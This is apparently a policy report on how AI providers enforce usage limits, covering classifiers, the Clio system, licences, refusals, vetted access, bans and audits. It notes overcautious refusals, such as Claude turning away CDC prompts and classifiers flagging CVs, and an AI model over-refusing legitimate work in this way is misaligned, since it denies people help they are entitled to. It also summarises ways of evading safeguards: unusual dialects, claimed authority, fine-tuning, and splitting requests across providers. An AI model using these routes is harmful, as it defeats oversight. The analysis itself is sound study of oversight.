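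Officials also had a practical objection, telling Axios that the military couldn't litigate individual uses with Anthropic before or after the fact (*Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, 2026). This is reasonable, since a commander can't explain a secret raid to every supplier whose software was involved. But if a provider can't see how its software is used or ask about it, it has to rely entirely on the customer's word that its limit is being followed.

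### OpenAI's claim to verify its limits

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) criticises other laboratories for relying mainly on usage policies, and claims that OpenAI's own arrangement will let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its limits. The three limits are on surveillance, autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system.

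The claim has three parts. The model runs only in the cloud, never on a device in the field such as a drone. OpenAI runs and updates its own misuse classifiers, which are programs that score prompts or outputs for signs of a forbidden use. OpenAI engineers with security clearances help the government, and cleared safety researchers are "in the loop".

If the arrangement works as described, OpenAI sees far more than Anthropic did. But the description is OpenAI's own, and it omits important details, such as how much of the traffic cleared staff may read. Even cleared staff can read a classified file only if they have a need to know. They may also be unable to tell managers who lack clearance what they have seen.

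Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a memo to Anthropic's employees, which The Information published and the California judgment quotes. His opinion deserves somewhat less weight because he was writing about a rival that had just taken over his company's business, but there are better reasons to doubt the safeguards.

A classifier reads text, but OpenAI's limits depend on facts outside the text. A request to rank 40 vehicles by threat looks the same whether an officer will study the list for an hour or a program will pass it straight to a weapon. Location records don't show whether the agency bought them or got a warrant. And because the contract ties its limits to existing law, a classifier may have to judge whether surveillance is lawful, a question on which lawyers with the full file can disagree.

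OpenAI also argues that fully autonomous weapons would need a model on the device, so a cloud-only deployment rules them out. This holds for a drone that has lost its radio link, but a weapon that stays connected could receive its targets from a model in a data centre.

### Analysing usage without reading conversations

Providers see much more in their consumer apps, but there the difficulty is volume. No team could read millions of messages a day, and most users would object if one tried. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to find patterns in Claude conversations without having staff read them. It works in five steps:

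1. A model summarises each conversation, for example by stating the task the user wanted done, and leaves out private details.
2. Software converts each summary into a list of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and sorts them into clusters.
3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster, again without private details.
4. The system groups thousands of small clusters under broader headings.
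5. Analysts browse the result as a map or a tree.

Between these steps, the system discards clusters that come from too few accounts or conversations. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the example of discarding clusters with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model then grades each remaining description for privacy, and the system removes any that fail.

To test accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. The system put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. To test privacy, they ran it on 5,000 real conversations and found no private information in the final clusters. Running the system costs $48.81 per 100,000 conversations.

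The 94% figure is for topics, in conversations that a model wrote to fit a list of categories and that were probably tidier than real ones. It is little evidence of how well the system could recognise a purpose. The privacy result is also less certain than it sounds, because *CLIOPATRA* is about extracting private information from this kind of output.

Anthropic uses a less private version to look for abuse. It omits the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. This version found a network of accounts generating keywords to manipulate search engines. No single conversation broke the usage policy, but a purpose that requires many requests tends to show in the pattern across them, and hundreds of near-identical requests from different accounts would be hard to explain innocently.

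A purpose that takes only a few requests may leave no pattern. Tamkin and colleagues say that their system isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse, can't establish what a user really intends and can't show what effects a conversation has in the world. A clean result also doesn't prove that nobody is misusing the model. Their published results exclude business customers. Safety investigations include some API traffic but leave out certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

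Newer systems have mostly improved privacy. In 2025, Google researchers published a similar method with differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one person's data can barely change the result. OpenAI used automated classifiers to label a sample of ChatGPT messages that year, so its researchers didn't read them. These methods are good for learning how the public uses AI, but the differential privacy guarantee also prevents the results from revealing an individual spy.

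### The same words for different purposes

Suppose someone asks a model to summarise everything a port official has said in public about a planned terminal. A journalist might use the summary to prepare for an interview, and a foreign intelligence officer might use it to recruit the official. Both could type the same words and get the same answer, so even a better classifier couldn't distinguish them by the text alone.

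Context sometimes reveals a user's purpose. The provider may know that the account belongs to a newspaper, or the user may have spent the previous hour asking how to approach someone with gambling debts. But users can lie about themselves, and a company between the user and the provider may pass on only the prompt.

People can also split a project into requests that may each be harmless alone, like the separate facts in a classified compilation. If the requests go to different providers, each provider sees only its own share and has no reason to suspect that there are others. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this gap in their own system. Even an auditor with a complete log of a doctor's referrals can't always tell whether the doctor made them for treatment or for profit, and AI providers rarely have a complete log of what a customer is doing.

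Classifiers therefore have to infer purpose from clues, which can mislead. When Tamkin and colleagues compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a separate model's ratings, the two broadly agreed across clusters of conversations (a correlation of 0.71). But the classifiers often flagged people who wanted help with a CV. The researchers suspected that this was because CVs, like requests to track someone, are full of personal information, which made the type of data a poor stand-in for the purpose. The classifiers also flagged statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, but flagged only 31% of conversations in a cluster of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes. These figures are from 2024, and newer classifiers probably make fewer such mistakes.

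### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms when the forbidden use is rare. Suppose that 100 of a million conversations serve a forbidden purpose, and that a classifier catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 0.5% of the rest. It would flag 95 forbidden conversations and about 5,000 permitted ones.

| | Forbidden | Permitted |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 95 | About 5,000 |
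| **Not flagged** | 5 | About 994,900 |
| **Total** | 100 | 999,900 |

Fewer than 2% of the flags are right. In general, if *p* is the share of conversations that are forbidden, *s* the share of those that the classifier catches and *f* the share of permitted conversations that it wrongly flags, then:

share of flags that are right = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

When *p* is tiny, the share of flags that are right depends mainly on how *f* compares with *p*. For half the flags to be right in this example, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one in 10,500 permitted conversations. If forbidden uses were 100 times as common, the original classifier's flags would be right about 66% of the time. Providers are better at catching spam than espionage partly because spam is more common.

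A provider that blocked every flagged conversation would turn away about 53 innocent users for each guilty one. Having people review the flags instead, at five minutes each, would take about 425 hours, or more than ten weeks of full-time work for one person. A second classifier could cut the flags to about 90 correct and 25 false if it were as accurate as the first and made unrelated mistakes, but two classifiers that read the same text will tend to make the same mistakes. Both are likely to misjudge the port official, and so is a human reviewer, who sees only the same text.

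### The privacy cost of checking

A provider usually has to read more of a customer's data to learn more about the customer's purpose. In the example, reviewers would look through about 5,000 innocent conversations to find 95 forbidden ones. Some of the innocent conversations would be about illnesses, divorces or unannounced products, and for those users the check might do more harm than the misuse it was meant to prevent.

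Rules that restrict AI by data sensitivity can also prevent a provider from checking what its model is used for. If a provider lets a hospital use its model to type up clinic letters but not to choose treatments, it can only find out whether doctors are complying by storing their prompts and reading some of them, and these are full of health data. The agreement that HIPAA requires between the hospital and the provider may not allow the provider to use the prompts this way. In the EU, monitoring is itself processing that needs a legal ground, and none of the exceptions in Article 9 of the GDPR was obviously written for enforcing a usage policy. If the hospital chooses zero data retention to protect its patients, that also removes the logs that would show a forbidden use.

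The conflict is sharpest on a classified network, where the government has the best reasons to keep outsiders away from the data and a forbidden use could kill people. More generally, customers with the most sensitive data tend to choose the channels where the provider sees least. A strict data-based limit may therefore make a provider's purpose-based limit impossible to check, even when the customer has nothing to hide.

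An automated check intrudes less than a human reader, especially if the software stores only a score for each prompt. But a score is hard to act on when nobody may read the conversation behind it. The customer could also run the check on its own machines and send the provider only a count of flagged requests. Claude Gov already recorded the scores, so the Department could in principle have shared such a count with Anthropic without revealing any prompts. Anthropic would still have had to trust the Department to report the count honestly.

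## What providers can do to enforce a purpose limit

Even a provider that never sees a customer's prompts has some control over how the customer uses its model. It can set terms before the sale, train the model to refuse certain requests, or decline to sell to someone it doesn't trust. If it can see the prompts, it can also block requests and close accounts. Providers usually combine several of these measures. How well each measure works depends largely on how much it requires the provider to know about the customer's purpose.

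### Usage policies

Customers accept the provider's usage policy when they open an account. If the provider finds that a customer has broken it, it can warn them, suspend their access or close the account. A policy can prohibit a purpose that software couldn't reliably recognise, such as tracking people without their consent. It also gives a cautious company's lawyers a reason to stop a project that the provider would never have discovered. It does little to stop people who don't expect to be caught.

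*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers and counted 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic's policy contained 69 of them, while that of the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates contained six. Restrictions on disinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but restrictions on medical advice appeared in eight and restrictions on weapons in seven.

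Klyman found little public information about enforcement. Of 14 developers that contributed to a set of transparency reports, ten gave some general details about enforcement, and eight disclosed whether users could appeal. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. Klyman suggested that some policies might be public relations, since publishing one costs nothing if the company doesn't invest in enforcing it. Amazon's cloud service offered models from at least seven developers with quite different rules, and Klyman found little evidence that cloud hosts like Amazon enforced each developer's policy.

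OpenAI once checked purposes in advance by reviewing the applications developers built on its models. The changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026) records that in October 2022 OpenAI let developers launch without approval. In November it stopped requiring them to register their applications and relied on monitoring instead. ChatGPT came out three weeks later, and OpenAI could hardly have reviewed every use by hand for a product with millions of users.

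### What the current policies require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, and OpenAI's followed eight days later. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter. The table also includes the 2023 licence for Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta. That licence is no longer current, but more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face were using it when Klyman wrote.

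| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta (Llama 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Medical uses** | A qualified person must review a diagnosis or treatment recommendation before anyone relies on it | No tools that give others advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is involved; human review of high-stakes actions | Human supervision of automated decisions that seriously harm someone's rights | No unlicensed medical practice |
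| **Financial uses** | A qualified person must review credit decisions and personal investment advice | Human review of high-stakes actions, including credit | Same rule as for medicine | No unlicensed financial practice, and no discrimination in credit |
| **Military uses** | No weapons development or targeting, though government contracts can set different terms | No weapons development or use; national security work needs OpenAI's approval | No rule that names weapons or the military | No military use |

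Under the three companies' policies, a lender could refuse loans based on grocery purchases as long as a person was suitably involved. Anthropic's requirements are the most detailed. The reviewer must understand the field and have the authority to change the recommendation, and the lender must tell the applicant that it used AI. A person must review loan approvals as well as refusals, but an insurer may pay a claim in full without human review.

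Anthropic exempts internal summaries and analysis that aren't the final recommendation. A loan officer could therefore ask Claude to summarise an applicant's purchases, refuse the loan a minute later and describe the summary as internal analysis. The US federal "principal basis" test has a similar gap.

A provider can also change its policy without changing the model. In October 2025 OpenAI barred people from using its services to provide tailored legal or medical advice without a licensed professional. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, written by the law firm Baker Donelson for its clients, said the tools would still answer such questions and interpreted the revision as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability. The current rule applies to people who build or offer advice tools for others, so someone who asks ChatGPT about their own chest pain doesn't break it.

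Providers' published usage policies do not reliably show what governments may do with their models. Anthropic's standard terms forbid "battlefield management", yet the military used Claude in a targeting platform under separate terms. In its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it does not categorically rule out uses related to targeting. It requires "appropriate human judgment" over the use of force, but not a human decision on every action a system takes. OpenAI expects its decisions on particular requests to build up a kind of case law, which it will share within the company.

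### Licences for open weights

A developer that lets people download its model can attach a behavioural-use licence, which allows anyone to copy and run the model on condition that they avoid certain uses. Someone who breaks the conditions loses that permission. The developer can't close their account, because running a downloaded model doesn't require one, but it could in theory sue for copyright infringement. The best-known of these licences, the Responsible AI Licenses, also require anyone who passes the model on to include the same restrictions.

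Klyman describes several obstacles to enforcing these licences. It is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. According to a legal analysis that Klyman cites, a company that passes on a model under a Responsible AI License doesn't have to enforce the restrictions against the next user, and the original developer can't sue that user.

No court is known to have enforced a behavioural restriction in a model licence. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's military had built a tool for military use from an early Llama model. Meta said this use was unauthorised and broke its policy, but the company had no way to take the model files back. Within days, Meta announced that American defence agencies and their contractors could use Llama despite its ban on military use. The licence had probably restrained American contractors more than the Chinese military, because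 the contractors' lawyers would have read it.

Klyman expects most businesses to comply with such licences because they fear legal trouble, so the restrictions have some effect even without lawsuits. The restrictions can also block useful work. The Llama 2 licence restricts uses involving heavy machinery, and Klyman points out that a robotics company might break it by using the model to turn spoken instructions into commands. Other developers, including Mistral with Mixtral and xAI with Grok-1, have released models under a standard open-source licence that allows any use.

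### Refusals and classifiers

Developers can train a model to decline some requests by showing it examples of what to refuse. This works even on networks the provider can't see. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help someone associated with Chinese law enforcement plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. This request was easy to judge because the user had stated the purpose. The refusal may have achieved little, however, since OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) mentions a Chinese influence operator who used more than one AI model.

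People can also get around refusals. Klyman cites researchers who did so by writing in uncommon dialects or claiming authority, and others who removed a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. Instructions in a prompt are even weaker. Weissman and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave emergency advice it had been told to withhold.

A misuse classifier is a separate check that can block the exchange or send the request to a weaker model. In a 2025 test, Anthropic's researchers tried 10,000 prompts designed to trick Claude into giving dangerous information on topics such as chemical weapons. Without classifiers, 86% of the prompts succeeded. With them, 4.4% did, and refusals of ordinary requests rose by only 0.38 percentage points. But these classifiers limit subject matter, which works because few people have a good reason to ask for such details. Classifiers are much harder to use on loan refusals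 or intelligence work, where the forbidden and permitted requests may be identical. Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that a blocked request doesn't necessarily break the rules.

The same difficulty probably explains why the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A question about how a pathogen spreads can look the same whether it comes from an epidemiologist or someone planning an attack. Anthropic could adapt the model for the agency because it knew who the customer was. A small university laboratory might have struggled to get the same help.

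### Vetted access

Anthropic now lets people apply for adjusted safeguards through its Cyber Verification Program and Life Sciences Verification Program. Its policy allows security researchers to look for flaws in software only if they own it or have permission to test it. The model may be unable to check whether a user has permission, but a person reviewing an application can ask for proof.

OpenAI grants exceptions case by case, after considering who the partner is, what it wants to do and which safeguards it will use. An exception covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. This process is similar to the application reviews that OpenAI stopped in 2022, but it applies to far fewer customers.

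Project Glasswing tied access to Anthropic's new Mythos model to defensive cybersecurity from the start. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would give selected organisations access so that they could secure their own software, and it did not release the model to the public. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, so there was some reason to give defenders a head start. The head start lasted about two months, until Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use in June, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

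Vetting checks the customer more than the use. A bank's security team and a criminal hacker would both begin by looking for the same flaws, and a provider that approves the bank still doesn't know what each of its employees will do. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cited news reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying Mythos. The NSA protects American government networks but also breaks into foreign ones, and it could use a flaw it finds for either purpose. Anthropic would have to rely on the agency to keep the two purposes separate.

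Vetted access also takes staff time and favours large organisations that the provider already knows. An independent researcher may find it harder to prove a good purpose than a company with a legal department. Vetted access therefore makes most sense for a few dangerous abilities that most customers can do without.

### Account bans

A provider can also wait to act until an account's history makes its purpose clearer. In October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian influence campaign. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that the Russian operatives used ChatGPT to help run a fake research organisation in Latin America, the Social Research Center, and to create fake leaked documents. The center's local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for. The Iranian campaign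 used seven invented journalists to get nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets.

Many of these requests would have looked harmless by themselves. The Iranian accounts asked for help improving articles and drafting pitches to editors, as real journalists do. But both groups also used ChatGPT for internal reports. The Russian accounts mostly used it to describe their work to their superiors, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, adds that these reports discussed pay, hiring and firing, which led OpenAI to conclude that the Russian group probably controlled the center. More careful operatives would have written these reports without ChatGPT, and OpenAI would not have seen them.

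By then the campaigns had achieved some success. The first Iranian article appeared in July 2025, 15 months before OpenAI announced the bans. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, the Russian group released a fake recording about a plan to shut off water to La Paz, and the Bolivian government had to deny it. OpenAI rates campaigns from 1 to 6 for impact, and few score above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4.

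Banned users can also come back. OpenAI already blocked access from Russia, but the Russian group got in through VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes another Russian operation, which the company had exposed in 2024 and caught again in 2025. That group was also using other companies' AI tools to make videos. The Social Research Center could probably continue without ChatGPT, since its employees produced much of its research themselves. Public exposure may hurt such a campaign more than the ban, because editors can stop accepting articles from a journalist they know is invented.

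### Audits and attestation

Bans work poorly against a lender that breaks Anthropic's rule on human review, because the breach happens in the lender's office, out of the provider's view. The provider could instead require a written attestation from the lender that it has followed the limit, or an audit by an outsider. Anthropic's usage policy requires a qualified reviewer but doesn't itself require the lender to record the reviews or show them to anyone.

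An audit could also reduce the conflict between checking what a model is used for and protecting data. For example, an auditor could visit a hospital and compare a sample of the model's treatment recommendations with the doctors' decisions. The auditor could then tell the provider whether doctors had reviewed the recommendations, without sharing any patient's record.

There is little evidence about how well this would work for general-purpose models. New York City's hiring law is a discouraging precedent, because employers could avoid the audit by deciding that the law didn't cover their tools. A provider could reduce this problem by requiring an audit from every customer in an industry, but some customers would switch to a competitor that didn't require one.

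OpenAI's principles call for government oversight officials to have access to high-risk national security deployments, with audit logs or misuse classifiers where the risk justifies them. OpenAI writes that it is not the right institution to oversee governments. Government officials may have the clearance and legal authority that a company lacks, but they work for the same government as the customer, so the value of their oversight depends largely on their independence.

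Providers' rules can discourage outsiders from testing their models. Klyman cites a study of seven major developers, none of which fully exempted researchers from its usage policy. OpenAI's current policy forbids "unsolicited safety testing", so a researcher could lose access for testing whether ChatGPT's limits work.

### Whether limits belong with the provider or the deployer

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that developers expect too much of the model. They give the example of a phishing email that tells an employee about an urgent deadline and asks them to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary work email, and the harm comes from the attachment, which the model never sees. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

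They conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, at the point where someone tries to use its output to cause harm. Email filters, for instance, can scan attachments. A provider that relies on refusals will miss misuse and also turn away people with innocent requests, as happened to the CDC.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow some exceptions. Sexual images of children are harmful whatever the user wants them for, so a model should refuse to make them. In other cases, refusing a whole category may be justified even though it blocks some legitimate requests. A model can't check whether the person in a nude image has consented, so many developers block all nudes.

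In *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, Cullen (2024) replies that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system around it or the setting where people use it. Cullen considers blanket statements either way unhelpful.

Another reply is that the provider is the only point that every use passes through. A regulator would have to find thousands of deployers, some of them abroad or in hiding, whereas a provider can close an account in minutes. The deployer may also be the one misusing the model, as with the Social Research Center, whose operators were never going to limit themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor accept part of this argument. They think misuse is much easier to identify afterwards than to prevent in the model, because an investigator can consider hundreds of requests together, along with evidence of an actual attack.

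This reply applies fully only when the provider runs the model itself and can read the traffic. It doesn't work for downloaded weights, and Anthropic couldn't have closed an account on the Department of War's classified network. Even a provider that can read the traffic still doesn't have the missing context.

Since 2024, some AI tools have gone from chatbots that read a single prompt to agents that work inside a company's email and files. An agent sees far more context, though a user can still hide the purpose from it. Models have also become more capable, so failing to refuse one request for help with a weapon could do more damage. That risk justifies accepting more mistaken refusals on a few subjects, but not on most office work.

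For loans and medical treatment, the case for putting the limit on the deployer seems stronger. A lender knows when it is making a credit decision and who reviewed it, and a regulator can find the lender. With spies and fraudsters, no deployer will cooperate, so a provider's crude checks may be the only ones before the harm happens.

### Legal duties that would help

The law gives providers little reason to enforce their usage policies and few ways to check what customers tell them. According to Klyman, the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to disclose these policies to regulators and to companies that build on the models, but not to enforce them. Since 2023, China has required providers to act against users who break the law, for example by suspending their access. Chinese guidance also lists 31 risks that developers must guard against, including subverting state power,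 so the same duty also requires providers to act as censors.

Narayanan and Kapoor suggest requiring anyone who hosts a model, whether open or closed, to meet standards for monitoring and reporting misuse. The standards would apply to companies that rent out access to open-weight models, which may not currently enforce any usage policy. They wouldn't apply to someone who runs a model on their own computer, and they would lead more companies to read private conversations.

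For consequential decisions, the most useful duty would be for deployers to keep records that a regulator can inspect. A lender could record what the model recommended, who reviewed it, how long the review took and what the lender decided. An inspector could then identify a clerk who spent only seconds approving each refusal. Colorado's new law will require deployers to keep records for three years, and the EU AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to keep system logs for at least six months. What the records contain matters as much as how long deployers keep them, because a log of the model's outputs alone won't show whether anyone thought about those outputs.

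Lawmakers could also require AI customers to certify their purpose and providers to check it, as the Fair Credit Reporting Act does for credit reports. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly obtain a credit report under false pretences. A similar penalty would deter violations of a usage policy more than the threat of a closed account does, at least among companies with something to lose.

These duties would be hardest to apply to the military, whose records would often be classified. Neither a provider nor an ordinary regulator could inspect them. Congress could give the job to cleared inspectors who don't report to the commanders using the model, and require them to publish at least the number of violations they find.
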